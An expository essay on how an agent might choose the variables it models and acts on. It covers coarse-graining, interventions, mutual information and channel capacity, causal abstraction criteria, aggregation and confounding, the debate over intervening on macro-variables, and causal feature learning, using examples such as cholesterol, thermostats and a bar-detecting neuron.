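# Choosing the level of abstraction at which an agent can best intervene

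## The question and the concepts it needs

The level of abstraction of a description is the amount of detail it keeps. A complete physical description of the air in a room would list the position and momentum of every molecule. A thermostat uses a single number for the same air, the temperature, which it measures with a sensor and controls by switching a heater on and off. For someone who is cold, the temperature is more useful, because nobody can steer the molecules one by one, but turning the dial brings the temperature to within a degree or so of where the person wants it.

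The example suggests a general rule: an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions, should describe the world in variables that its actions reliably affect. People who study causes seldom need to state this rule. In *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, Cohen (2022) observed that scientists usually start with meaningful variables, such as the employment rate or the cholesterol level, and that existing frameworks for causal modelling give no guidance on how to choose them. A robot that learns about its surroundings by trial starts without such variables, and on Cohen's account it must learn both the variables and the skills for setting them.

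The rule covers both modelling (which variables an agent should use to represent the world and to plan) and value (which variables it should care about for their own sake), and the answers can differ. A parent may model a bedroom by its temperature, because the heater controls that, yet care about the health of the child asleep in it, which the heater affects only slightly. Someone could accept that control is a good guide to modelling but deny that it has any bearing on value.

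People change levels easily in daily life. *Causality in the human niche* (2025), a paper on what machine learning could take from human causal reasoning, gives the example of marbles. Anyone who has played billiards can follow a collision between two marbles, but when a whole pile spills across the floor, people fall back on aggregates such as mean velocity or total volume. According to the paper, people often choose the scale that suits the task, but the exact benefits and drawbacks of working at several scales are still a largely open problem.

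### Microstates and macro-variables

A microstate is a complete description of the system at the finest level considered. For a gas of *n* molecules, it consists of 6*n* numbers, three for each molecule's position and three for its momentum (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics*, 2023). The investigator chooses the finest level, so an economist who studies unemployment can take the list of who has a job and who doesn't as the microstate and ignore any finer detail.

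A macro-variable is a variable whose value is determined by the microstate, and many microstates usually share the same value. The temperature of the room cannot change unless something about the molecules changes, but the molecules can change without changing the temperature, as when two identical molecules trade positions and momenta. Each microstate that gives a macro-variable a particular value is a realization of that value. Coarse-graining is the rule that groups together microstates that give the macro-variable the same value. Every possible microstate belongs to exactly one group.

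Four numbered molecules in a box illustrate this. If the microstate records only whether each molecule is in the left or right half, there are sixteen microstates. The macro-variable, the number of molecules on the left, has five possible values, from 0 to 4, with 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 realizations respectively. Someone who knows only that two molecules are on the left has narrowed the sixteen microstates to six but cannot tell which two molecules they are.

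The coarse description still describes the same box. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes this point with the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of any information-processing system. All the physical devices that execute one algorithm form a group, and all the algorithms that compute one function form a larger group, so one coarse-graining can be applied to the result of another. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) compares coarse-graining to lossy compression, in which most of the detail is lost but the macro-level description remains predictive.

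The microstates do not determine how to group them. One could equally count the molecules in the top half of the box, or the even-numbered molecules on the left. The choice of grouping is also a problem in physics. In 1877 Ludwig Boltzmann identified the equilibrium state of a gas, the one in which it settles, by dividing the possible positions and momenta of a single particle into a grid and counting the particles in each cell. His argument works only if the grid lines run parallel to the position and momentum axes, and it fails if the cells shrink towards zero size. Physicists and philosophers have offered several justifications for the grid, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds none of them entirely satisfactory.

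A way of grouping states can be good for prediction but bad for choosing actions. Suppose a bedroom is at 15 degrees on two evenings. On Monday the heater is on and the window is open, and on Tuesday the heater is off and the window is shut. A description by temperature alone groups the two evenings together, but warming the room requires closing the window on Monday and turning on the heater on Tuesday. More data may not correct this kind of mistake. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) examines agents that learn their own abstractions, including agents built on active inference, a theory in which a single objective governs both how an agent represents the world and how it acts. An abstraction that merges two states with different best actions can score higher than the true one whatever the agent does, and the evidence the agent gathers while acting on the merged abstraction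 cannot refute it.

### Observing and intervening

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable that has causes within the model, an equation that gives its value in terms of those causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level depends on whether the gas is connected and the position of the knob, which runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high). The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter and is zero otherwise. How well the meat cooks depends on the flame and whether there is meat on the grill. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone presses the igniter and the meat is on the grill, then the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

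An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), sets a variable from outside the system, overriding its usual causes and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To work out the effect of do(Flame = 1), one replaces the equation for the flame with "Flame = 1" and solves the equations again. The gas level stays at 3, because it is upstream of the flame, and the meat comes out rare. A cook who only observes a low flame, knowing that the gas is connected and the igniter pressed, can infer that the knob is at low. But if the cook intervened, by shutting off the normal gas supply and making a low flame with kerosene and a match, the cook could infer nothing about the knob from the flame.

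The barometer is the standard example of the difference between predicting an outcome and changing it. A fall in atmospheric pressure lowers the needle and also brings on a storm, so a low reading predicts bad weather, but pushing the needle down with a finger doesn't make a storm more likely. In symbols, P(storm | needle low) is well above the ordinary chance of a storm, while P(storm | do(needle low)) equals that ordinary chance. The reading is still useful to a sailor, who can stay in port when it is low.

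Not every way of changing a variable counts as an intervention. If an experimenter set a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, the needle would still be correlated with storms, even though it doesn't cause them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* therefore suggests setting the needle with a randomizing device. Another problem is that giving patients a drug may help them through the placebo effect, even if the drug itself does nothing. Philosophers want a "surgical" change, one that can affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. On this basis, Woodward (2007) defines *X* as a cause of *Y* if and only if there are possible interventions on *X* under which *X* and *Y* would be correlated.

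Setting a macro-variable does not determine which of its realizations occurs. Turning the thermostat to 21 degrees brings about one of a vast number of realizations of that temperature. Calculating the effect of setting a macro-variable therefore requires a convention for assigning probabilities to those realizations. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026), for example, spreads the probability as evenly as possible over them.

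### Measuring influence in bits

Comparing how reliably actions affect different variables requires a measure of reliability, and information theory has several. We can define them using the example of a light switch and its lamp, where *X* is the position of the switch and *Y* is the state of the lamp.

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at it. It is H(*Y*) = −Σ p(*y*) log₂ p(*y*), measured in bits. A lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of 1 bit, and a lamp that is always on has an entropy of 0. If *Y* is the state of the lamp and *X* is the position of its switch, the conditional entropy H(*Y*|*X*) is the average uncertainty about the lamp that remains once one knows the switch position. Mutual information, I(*X*;*Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y*|*X*), is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other,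 and it is the same in both directions. Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, shows that it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, so it detects every kind of dependence, including kinds that a correlation coefficient can miss.

Suppose that someone puts the switch up half the time and down half the time. If the switch works 100% of the time, its position determines the lamp's state, and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the switch works 90% of the time and otherwise puts the lamp in the opposite state, the lamp is still on half the time, so H(*Y*) is still 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.47 bits, which leaves a mutual information of 0.53 bits. Failing one time in ten removes nearly half the information because you can't tell from the switch which throws have failed. The mutual information falls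 to zero if the switch fails half the time, but returns to 1 bit if it fails every time, because its position then determines the lamp's state again.

These figures depend on how the person uses the switch.

| Switch | Up half the time | Up 90% of the time | Never moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works 100% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| Works 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 0.21 bits | 0 bits |

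Channel capacity removes this dependence. It is the largest mutual information between input and output over all choices of input probabilities p(*x*): C = max I(*X*;*Y*). Both switches reach this maximum when their inputs are equally likely, so their capacities are 1 bit and 0.53 bits. MacKay (2003) derives the same 0.53 bits for a disk drive that flips a tenth of the bits it stores.

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that capacity is also the highest rate at which messages can be sent with as few errors as one likes. A person with the faulty switch could signal to a friend across the street at close to 0.53 bits per throw, almost without error, by spreading each message over very many throws. This doesn't help someone who wants the light on now, because a single throw still gives the wrong result one time in ten.

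None of these quantities distinguishes observation from intervention until we specify where the probabilities come from. Suppose storms and calm days are equally common, and the barometer reads low before 90% of storms and 10% of calm days. The reading then carries 0.53 bits about the weather, as much as the faulty switch carries about its lamp. If an experimenter sets both the needle and the switch by coin toss, the needle carries no information about the weather, but the switch still carries 0.53 bits about the lamp. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, therefore measure causal influence by computing the capacity from the probabilities of *Y* under interventions on *X*.

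The data-processing inequality states that processing or summarizing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about its source. If a summary *Z* is a function of the signal *Y*, then I(*X*;*Z*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*), where *X* is the source. Anyone who has *Y* can compute *Z*, and so already has whatever *Z* reveals about *X*, though *Z* may omit some of what *Y* reveals.

Chodrow's proof also gives the exact size of the loss, which is I(*X*;*Y*|*Z*), the information that *Y* still provides about *X* once *Z* is known. In the room, suppose *X* is the position of the thermostat dial, *Y* the microstate of the air an hour later and *Z* its temperature. For any given pattern of using the dial, the temperature cannot carry more information about the dial than the molecules do. It carries just as much if, once the temperature is known, the remaining detail about the molecules provides no further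 information about the dial's position. A coarse description can therefore carry at most as much information as the fine one, so its advantages have to lie elsewhere, for instance in easier computation or less trouble with noise.

### The criteria

Researchers have proposed several formal criteria for choosing variables. Consistency of interventions requires that setting a macro-variable have one definite effect; if the effect depends on which microstate realizes the variable's value, the intervention is ambiguous. This criterion belongs to the study of causal abstraction, which *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes as determining when a high-level model can safely stand in for a low-level one. Causal feature learning groups microstates that have the same effect on a chosen outcome. Eberhardt's rule in *Causal Macro Variables* is to merge such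 states unless doing so would make a manipulation ambiguous. Another approach groups states by value, separating two states only if telling them apart would ever improve what the agent can achieve. Effective information is used to compare scales by how strongly the present determines the future. It is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state when an intervention sets the current state uniformly at random. Empowerment, the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later senses, measures how much of a perceptible difference the agent could make. In engineering, a system is controllable if inputs can steer its state to any chosen value. Research on learned controllable features studies whether an agent can discover from its own experience which aspects of its surroundings it can change.

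## When an intervention on a macro-variable has a definite effect

### Total cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol in two main forms, low-density lipoprotein (LDL) and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), and total cholesterol is roughly their sum. Researchers once thought that the total was an important cause of heart disease, and they ran trials of diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that a higher total led to more heart disease, and others found that it led to less. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) retells the case, which Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines had used in 2004 to show how a manipulation can be ambiguous. According to the medical consensus reported in the paper, LDL promotes heart disease and HDL protects against it, so two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects.

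To illustrate the size of the problem with invented figures, suppose a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, in per cent, is 3 + 0.1 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL.

| Invented example | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any diet | 120 | 50 | 170 | 10% |
| Diet A | 150 | 50 | 200 | 13% |
| Diet B | 120 | 80 | 200 | 7% |

"Set total cholesterol to 200" is an ambiguous intervention because it describes both diets. If a fraction *q* of the patients in a trial follow diet A and the rest follow diet B, their average risk is 7 + 6*q* per cent. Raising the total therefore appears to add three points of risk in a trial that uses only diet A, remove three in a trial that uses only diet B, and have no effect in a trial split evenly. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, points out that the ambiguity remains even if the trial has no random error and no confounding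 (no hidden common cause of the treatment and the outcome).

Dong also stresses that an intervention is ambiguous only relative to an outcome. If another health outcome depended on the total alone, setting the total to 200 would have a definite effect on that outcome. An agent therefore can't sort variables into good and bad before it knows which outcomes it wants to predict.

### Exact transformation

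Rubenstein and colleagues turned this problem into a test of whether a coarse causal model agrees with a fine one. Each model has equations, probabilities for the outside influences that the equations don't explain, and a list of allowed interventions. The modeller chooses this list, which need not include every conceivable intervention.

The test starts with a map between states, τ, which gives the coarse state that corresponds to each fine state. For cholesterol, τ turns (LDL, HDL, risk) into (LDL + HDL, risk). It also needs a map between interventions, ω, which assigns a coarse intervention to every allowed fine one. For example, ω sends do(LDL = 150, HDL = 50) to do(total = 200). The modeller then does two calculations for each allowed intervention *i*. One carries out *i* in the fine model and summarizes the result with τ. The other carries out ω(*i*) directly in the coarse model. The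 coarse model is an exact transformation of the fine one if the two calculations always give the same probabilities:

τ(P<sub>fine</sub> under do(*i*)) = P<sub>coarse</sub> under do(ω(*i*)), for every allowed *i*.

*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) requires interventions and transformations to "commute", meaning that intervening and then summarizing gives the same answer as summarizing and then intervening.

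An intervention on total cholesterol has no definite effect on risk. Intervening with diet A and then summarizing gives a total of 200 and a risk of 13%, while diet B gives the same total and a risk of 7%. Both diets correspond to do(total = 200), but the coarse model can assign only one risk to that intervention.

The map ω must meet two further conditions. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one fine intervention, so that it can actually be carried out. The map must also preserve order, which means that if one fine intervention adds to another, the same must hold for their coarse counterparts. Suppose one lamp is always on, another flickers at random, and the macro-variable is the number of lamps lit. Switching off the flickering lamp sets the number to 1, and switching off the other lamp as well sets it to 0. The second action adds to the first in the fine model, but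 in the coarse model "set the number to 0" contradicts "set the number to 1". A coarse model can have this defect even when all its probabilities are correct, so Rubenstein and colleagues rule it out separately.

Intervening on an average sometimes has a definite effect. Suppose two taps feed three tanks and every litre from either tap ends up in one of the tanks. If the taps deliver 6 litres each on average, the tanks receive 12 litres in total, or 4 litres each on average, however the water divides among them. More generally, suppose *n* causes act linearly on *m* effects, and the only interventions allowed set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both. The averages then form an exact transformation if each cause has the same total influence, *a*, on the effects. The average effect equals *an*/*m* times the average cause, plus noise. (The 2017 paper prints the factor as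 *a*/*m*, but the algebra gives *an*/*m*.) If one tap leaked half its water, the same average flow from the taps could leave different amounts in the tanks, depending on how much came from each tap, and the intervention would be ambiguous again.

Whether intervening on a macro-variable has a definite effect depends on which interventions are allowed. In a population where everyone's HDL is 50 and every available diet changes only LDL, changing total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease, with a risk of 0.1 × total − 7. Once diet B is available, the effect becomes ambiguous. So when an agent learns a new kind of action, a variable it could rely on before can become ambiguous.

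### Deriving the interventions from the states

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is too permissive. In their most extreme example, two models each allow only the intervention of doing nothing, and each assigns all probability to a single set of background conditions. The models can then be about unrelated things and still count as exact transformations of each other, because the test doesn't compare their predictions in other circumstances. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold whatever the probabilities of the background conditions.

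The freedom to choose ω causes a different problem. Suppose the second doorbell in one house rings whenever the first does. In another house the bells are unconnected, but the only allowed interventions set both bells to the same state. If ω maps "set the first bell" to "set both bells", the models of the two houses agree perfectly, and each counts as a transformation of the other. Yet the first bell causes the second to ring only in the first house, and neither model is a coarser description of the other.

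Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by deriving ω from τ. A fine intervention fixes some variables and leaves the others open, so it is compatible with a set of fine states, which τ maps to a set of coarse states. If these are exactly the states compatible with some coarse intervention, that coarse intervention is the counterpart of the fine one. Otherwise the fine intervention has no counterpart and must be removed from the list. For example, setting LDL to 150 and HDL to 50 fixes the total at 200 and leaves the risk open, which matches do(total = 200). Setting LDL to 150 while leaving HDL open allows any total from 150 upwards, which matches no setting of the total. A coarse model is a τ-abstraction if it passes the test with this derived map and each of its states has a fine counterpart.

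Their voting example shows what the rule excludes. A campaign can air one, both or neither of two advertisements to sway 99 voters in three groups of 33. The coarse model records only the number of yes votes from each group and which side won. Airing an advertisement means the same thing in both models. Making a particular voter vote yes has no counterpart in the coarse model, because the group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33.

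A τ-abstraction can still contain variables that cannot be set independently. For example, two variables might count the black pixels in the upper half and the left half of a 100 by 100 grid of black and white pixels. The halves share a quadrant of 2,500 pixels, so if the upper half is all black, the left half has at least 2,500 black pixels. One can set the two counts together, but setting one can limit the values the other can take. Beckers and Halpern therefore define a strong abstraction, in which every intervention on the coarse variables has a fine counterpart. The two counts fail this requirement, but their sum meets it. Beckers and Halpern expect the most useful case in practice to be a constructive abstraction, which is a strong abstraction that sorts the fine variables into separate clusters and computes each coarse variable from one cluster.

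### Approximate abstraction

Few variables used in science pass an exact test. The ideal gas law is slightly wrong about every real gas, but engineers rely on it. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) therefore measures how far a coarse model's results are from those of the detailed model. The modeller chooses a distance between coarse states, then compares the coarse state each model gives for every allowed intervention and every set of background conditions. The coarse model is an approximate abstraction with error α if the largest gap is at most α. With α = 0, this is the exact definition.

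If only diets A and B are allowed, the best coarse model predicts a 10% risk at a total of 200. This prediction is off by three percentage points for either diet, and any other would be off by more for one of them.

However, the worst case can be absurd. In the paper's example, one way to set a room to an average of 70°F is to superheat one corner and freeze the rest, but no one who turns up a thermostat worries about this. Beckers and colleagues therefore add an intervention distribution, which gives the probability of each fine intervention when someone carries out the coarse one. They then average over realizations instead of taking the worst case. A heater with a fan makes fairly even warmth very likely, so the strange cases barely affect the average. In the cholesterol example, suppose that nine in ten patients who are told to reach 200 follow diet A. A coarse model that predicts 13%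 is right about those nine and wrong by six points about the tenth, for an average error of 0.6 points.

*Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) objects that fine models have so many variables, and so many possible interventions, that practitioners will struggle to agree on the weights. This is a serious problem for scientists who need one answer for everyone, but less serious for a single agent, because the weights then describe the agent's own equipment, such as the heater and its fan, and the agent can estimate them by acting and observing the results. The estimate holds only while the equipment stays the same. If the fan breaks, the same thermostat setting produces different realizations.

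### How aggregation creates and removes confounding

Ambiguity can affect whether two macro-variables are confounded, as well as the size of an effect. Zhu and colleagues call two macro-variables confounded if observing a value of the first and setting it to that value lead to different probabilities for the second, as with the barometer and the storm. They show that aggregation can produce this difference even without a hidden common cause.

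In their example, two identical shops sell the same two products, one priced higher than the other. Sales of the two products vary independently, and each owner wants to know how total revenue depends on the total number of units sold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the products cost $10 and $2 and that each sells an average of 100 units a day, with equal variation. Average revenue is then $1,200 a day. On days when total sales happen to be 220 units, each product has sold 110 units on average, and average revenue is $1,320.

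The owner of shop A raises total sales to 220 by reproducing the mix of products that usually goes with that total. Revenue averages $1,320, as the records suggest, and the owner concludes that the relation between sales and revenue is free of confounding. The owner of shop B advertises only the cheap product until total sales reach 220. The shop now sells an average of 100 expensive units and 120 cheap ones, for $1,240. Because days with 220 sales used to bring in $80 more, this owner wrongly suspects a hidden common cause. The revenues differ because the two owners realized the same total with different mixes of products.

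In general, if the prices are α₁ and α₂ and the variances of sales are σ₁² and σ₂², each extra unit in shop A adds (α₁σ₁² + α₂σ₂²)/(σ₁² + σ₂²) to revenue, which is $6 here. Each extra unit in shop B adds α₂, or $2.

Aggregation can also hide real confounding. Suppose every customer who takes a unit on promotion also buys one at full price. Promotions then raise both full-price sales and revenue, so they confound the relation between the two for each product. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the full prices differ enough, the owner can choose which products to push so that revenue at each total matches the past records. The confounding then disappears from the totals. If all the full prices are the same, no mix of products can do this, because every mix of a given size earns the same revenue.

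They call shop A's method a natural macro-intervention. It brings about each realization with the same probability that the realization has among cases observed, without intervention, to have that value of the macro-variable. If the fine variables are unconfounded, a natural macro-intervention has exactly the effect that observation suggests, and one can work it out without knowing the fine-grained equations. Interventions on gases at equilibrium are natural without anyone arranging it. Whether an experimenter measures the volume or sets it, the microstates end up spread evenly over those compatible with the macroscopic values. This helps explain why thermostats are so dependable.

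Other systems don't produce natural interventions automatically. A retailer with thousands of products would have to draw a sales target for each one from the right distribution, which Zhu and colleagues admit can be costly. A natural intervention that sets total cholesterol to 200 would have to give patients the mixes of LDL and HDL found among people whose total is already 200, and neither diet A nor diet B does. The result also depends on the population, since people in another population may reach 200 with a different mix.

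The "usual" mix can be ambiguous when causes form a chain. Suppose an advertising campaign raises total sales, which raise delivery costs, and also shifts sales towards heavy goods. Sales of 220 then cost more to deliver during the campaign than at other times, and the usual mix at 220 could mean the mix on all days or the mix on campaign days. Zhu and colleagues prove that the choice makes no difference exactly when the campaign provides no further information about delivery costs once total sales are known. An investigator can check this from the macro-variables alone.

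### Whether setting a variable must leave its realization alone

The examples so far depend on being able to intervene on a macro-variable, which some philosophers have denied is possible. A macro-variable supervenes on the microstate, meaning that it never changes without a change in the microstate. But under Woodward's 2003 definition, which Dong sets out, a surgical intervention must not affect the outcome by any route that bypasses the variable.

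Heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, because the heater speeds up the molecules, which then push harder on the walls. This looks like a route from the heater to the pressure that bypasses the temperature. An intervention on the temperature would have to block that route by holding the molecules' motion fixed, but then the temperature couldn't change either. It seems to follow that nobody can intervene on the temperature, and so, on an account that defines causes through interventions, that temperature causes nothing. Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that Woodward's theory does imply that supervening properties don't cause the effects of their micro-level bases. Much of the debate is about the mind, because a similar argument would imply that beliefs and desires have no influence on behaviour.

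Woodward defended his approach against such criticism in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) and gave a fuller answer in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022). On his view, an intervention sets the macro-variable and at the same time changes its realization to fit the new value, so he rejects the demand that the realization stay unchanged. The realization isn't a confounder, because it isn't a separate influence that happens to vary with the temperature. This requires amending the definition of an intervention so that a route through the realization no longer counts as bypassing the macro-variable.

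The dispute continues despite the amendment. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) regard a series of objections, culminating in a 2018 paper by Baumgartner, as the most threatening that remain. The worry is that if every intervention changes both levels at once, no experiment can show that the higher level contributes anything.

An agent deciding what to do can leave that question open. Both sides agree that turning on the heater speeds up the molecules and raises the pressure. The agent needs to know whether different realizations of the same temperature produce the same pressure, which is the consistency requirement again. Rellihan, in a 2024 article on mental causation, reports that Woodward now includes this requirement in his own account, so a higher-level variable counts as a cause only if its effect does not depend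 on how the variable is realized. Temperature meets this condition for the pressure of a gas at a fixed volume, but total cholesterol does not meet it for heart disease.

### Which actions count as interventions

A causal model predicts what follows do(*X* = *x*), but people carry out actions, such as prescribing a diet. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) examines which actions count as which interventions and shows that the obvious answer makes causal models impossible to refute.

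Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL, with simplified numbers. LDL and HDL vary independently, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and an index of heart disease equals 2 × LDL − HDL on average. People whose total is one unit above average are, on average, half a unit above average in both LDL and HDL, so their expected index is 2 × ½ − ½ = ½. A coarse model in which the total causes the disease fits these data perfectly. It predicts that raising the total by one unit raises the index by half a unit.

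If a diet raises LDL by one unit and leaves HDL unchanged, total cholesterol rises by one unit and the index rises by two. This seems to refute the coarse model, but a defender could reply that the diet altered the relation between total cholesterol and heart disease, so it was not an intervention on total cholesterol alone. On this view, only actions that preserve that relation should count, such as a diet that raises LDL and HDL by half a unit each, and the model's prediction is correct for those actions.

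The defender's rule counts an action as an intervention on a variable if the action sets that variable as intended and leaves the model's other relations unchanged. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this rule, no possible experiment can refute a model that fits the observational data. They also show that this circular rule is hard to avoid, because it follows from four principles. The first is that an action counts as an intervention whenever it produces exactly the results the model predicts for that intervention. The second is that an action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted results. The third is that whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions the model includes. The fourth is that an action does not count as an intervention if it creates dependencies that the model's causal graph rules out.

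One solution is to count every action that changes a single variable in the intended way as an intervention on that variable, whatever else happens. The diet then refutes the total-cholesterol model, as it should. But if an agent has many available actions, they may refute almost every sensible model.

Another way to give the intervention a definite effect is to count only the simplest action that brings about the intended value. If researchers pay people to smoke a pack of cigarettes in a week and the participants also start exercising to compensate, the study no longer measures the effect of smoking, because adding exercise is not the simplest way of taking up smoking. But the result then depends on the measure of simplicity, as a small game in the paper shows. A player can go to any of three squares on the left or three on the right. Two of the left squares give a reward of +1 and the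 third gives −1. A player who has moved at random models the game by side alone and expects to win on the left two times in three. This model is correct if the simplest way of going left is to pick a left square at random. It is wrong if the simplest way is to take the shortest walk, because that always leads to the losing square.

The game bears directly on how an agent should choose variables. Agents that save effort do not sample realizations at random, so a variable that looked reliable during random exploration can mislead them once they start to act efficiently.

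Jørgensen and colleagues also find a regress in the theory of causal abstraction. The theory uses the map ω to interpret coarse interventions in terms of fine ones, but something must determine which actions count as the fine interventions, and these are usually ambiguous too. Even "perform the cataract operation" can be carried out by different surgeons, at different times of day and with different equipment. They consider artificial neural networks a rare exception, because an experimenter can set the activation of each unit directly.

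### Many descriptions pass

A consistency test can rule out a set of variables, but it doesn't show which of the passing sets to use. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that leaving the fine model unchanged is an exact transformation, so the finest description always passes their test. At the other extreme, Jørgensen and colleagues note that a variable that always equals zero gives a valid causal model, because the model makes no prediction that could fail. LDL minus HDL also passes in the invented cholesterol example. The risk there is 3 + 0.1 × (LDL − HDL) percent, so every diet that brings the difference to 70 gives a risk of 10%.

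The stricter rules about actions sometimes favour the coarse model. Suppose an outcome depends on the sum of two quantities, and some of the agent's actions change both. If any action that sets the first quantity counts as an intervention on that quantity alone, these actions refute the fine model, because it predicts that the second quantity will not change. They do not refute a model that includes only the sum and the outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues present such cases as a new reason to prefer high-level models, though the advantage depends on the rule for what counts as an intervention.

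Rubenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they have no criterion for choosing among exact transformations. They suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be better than an accurate but complicated one, but they don't say how much accuracy to give up. Jørgensen and colleagues list further requirements a modeller might impose, including that every intervention in the model can be carried out by some available action and that every variable has its own intervention. Together these two requirements exclude the constant, but they leave open whether to keep LDL and HDL separate or keep only their difference. The difference is enough for someone who cares only about heart disease, but inadequate if another outcome depends on the total. Causal feature learning therefore starts by fixing the outcome.

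## Grouping states by their effects: causal feature learning

### Proportionality

Suppose a pigeon trained to peck only at red cards is shown a scarlet card, and it pecks. The philosopher Stephen Yablo, who introduced this example in 1992, held that the pigeon pecked because the card was red, not because it was scarlet. "Scarlet" is too specific, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. "Brightly coloured" is too general, because the pigeon ignores bright green. Yablo called a cause proportional to its effect if it is neither too specific nor too general.

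His definition compares a property with its more specific forms, such as red with scarlet. The general property screens off the specific one if the effect would still have occurred with the general property but without the specific one. Red screens off scarlet because a crimson card would have had the same effect. A property is enough for the effect if it screens off all of its more specific forms, and the effect requires the property if no more general property screens it off. A cause is proportional if it meets both conditions, as red does.

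Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected in 2012 that such a requirement rejects causal claims that seem true. Suppose a quantity *Y* depends on *X*, and *Y* is 6 when *X* is either 3 or 22. If *X* is 3, then "*X* = 3 caused *Y* = 6" is more specific than it needs to be, but it hardly seems false. Woodward accepts this objection in *Proportionality* (2021) and treats proportionality as a matter of degree. On his view, "any coloured card makes the pigeon peck" is false because it asserts a dependence that doesn't exist. The claim about scarlet has the milder fault of leaving out the pigeon's response to other shades of red. This weaker version is enough for choosing variables, since an agent can prefer the more useful description without deciding whether the others are false.

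### Observational and causal classes

In *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) arrived at much the same idea through computer vision. They wanted to find which features of an image cause a behaviour, such as the firing of a neuron, when nobody has listed the candidates in advance. The microstate is the image *I*, made up of all its pixel values. The variable *T* is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Hidden circumstances, *H*, may influence both the image and the behaviour.

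Causal feature learning sorts the images in two ways. The observational partition puts images *i* and *j* in the same class if the behaviour *T* is equally likely when either one occurs naturally, so that P(*T* | *I* = *i*) = P(*T* | *I* = *j*). The causal partition puts them in the same class if *T* is equally likely when someone sets the image to *i* or to *j* and changes nothing else, so that P(*T* | man(*I* = *i*)) = P(*T* | man(*I* = *j*)). Here "man" means manipulating the whole microstate, and "do" is reserved for interventions on macro-variables. The target macro-variable, *C*, is the image's causal class.

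Both probabilities average over the hidden circumstances, but with different weights:

P(*T* | *I* = *i*) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(*T* | *i*, *h*) P(*h* | *i*)

P(*T* | man(*I* = *i*)) = Σ<sub>h</sub> P(*T* | *i*, *h*) P(*h*)

An image that occurs naturally is evidence about the circumstances that produced it, so the first formula uses the probabilities of those circumstances given the image. The second formula uses their unconditional probabilities, because the image doesn't provide this evidence when an experimenter chooses it.

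The paper's main example is a neuron that responds to bars. A coin toss decides whether a hidden circumstance holds, such as a tree standing nearby. The tree puts a vertical bar in the image and, by a route that doesn't involve the image, makes the neuron more likely to fire. A second coin toss decides whether the image contains a horizontal bar, which also makes the neuron more likely to fire. *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) gives the probability of firing as zero with neither the tree nor the horizontal bar, one third with the tree alone, two thirds with the horizontal bar alone, and one with both.

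| Image contains | Chance of firing when the image occurs naturally | Chance of firing when an experimenter shows the image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither bar | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical bar only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal bar only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both bars | 1 | 5/6 |

When the image with only a horizontal bar occurs naturally, the missing vertical bar means there is no tree, so the chance of firing is 2/3. When an experimenter shows the same image, there is a tree half the time, so the chance is the average of 2/3 and 1, which is 5/6.

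Both bars predict firing. Across natural images, the chance that the neuron fires is 2/3 with a vertical bar and 1/3 without one, and 5/6 with a horizontal bar and 1/6 without one. But drawing a vertical bar has no effect on the neuron. The images fall into four observational classes but only two causal classes, and *C* is the presence of a horizontal bar.

Chalupka and colleagues also define a spurious correlate, *S*, which distinguishes the observational classes within each causal class. Here *S* is the presence of a vertical bar. Together *C* and *S* contain all the information in the image about the behaviour, and no other variable that contains all of it has lower entropy. An intervention on *C* must leave *S* unchanged, so an experimenter who adds a horizontal bar must not erase a vertical one.

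This separation of causal from merely predictive information can be incomplete. Suppose every image is either all black or all white, and a hidden circumstance influences both the image and the behaviour. Each partition then has two classes, so *S* has nothing left to distinguish. But seeing a black image and choosing to show one still lead to different predictions about the behaviour, so *C* carries some information that isn't causal.

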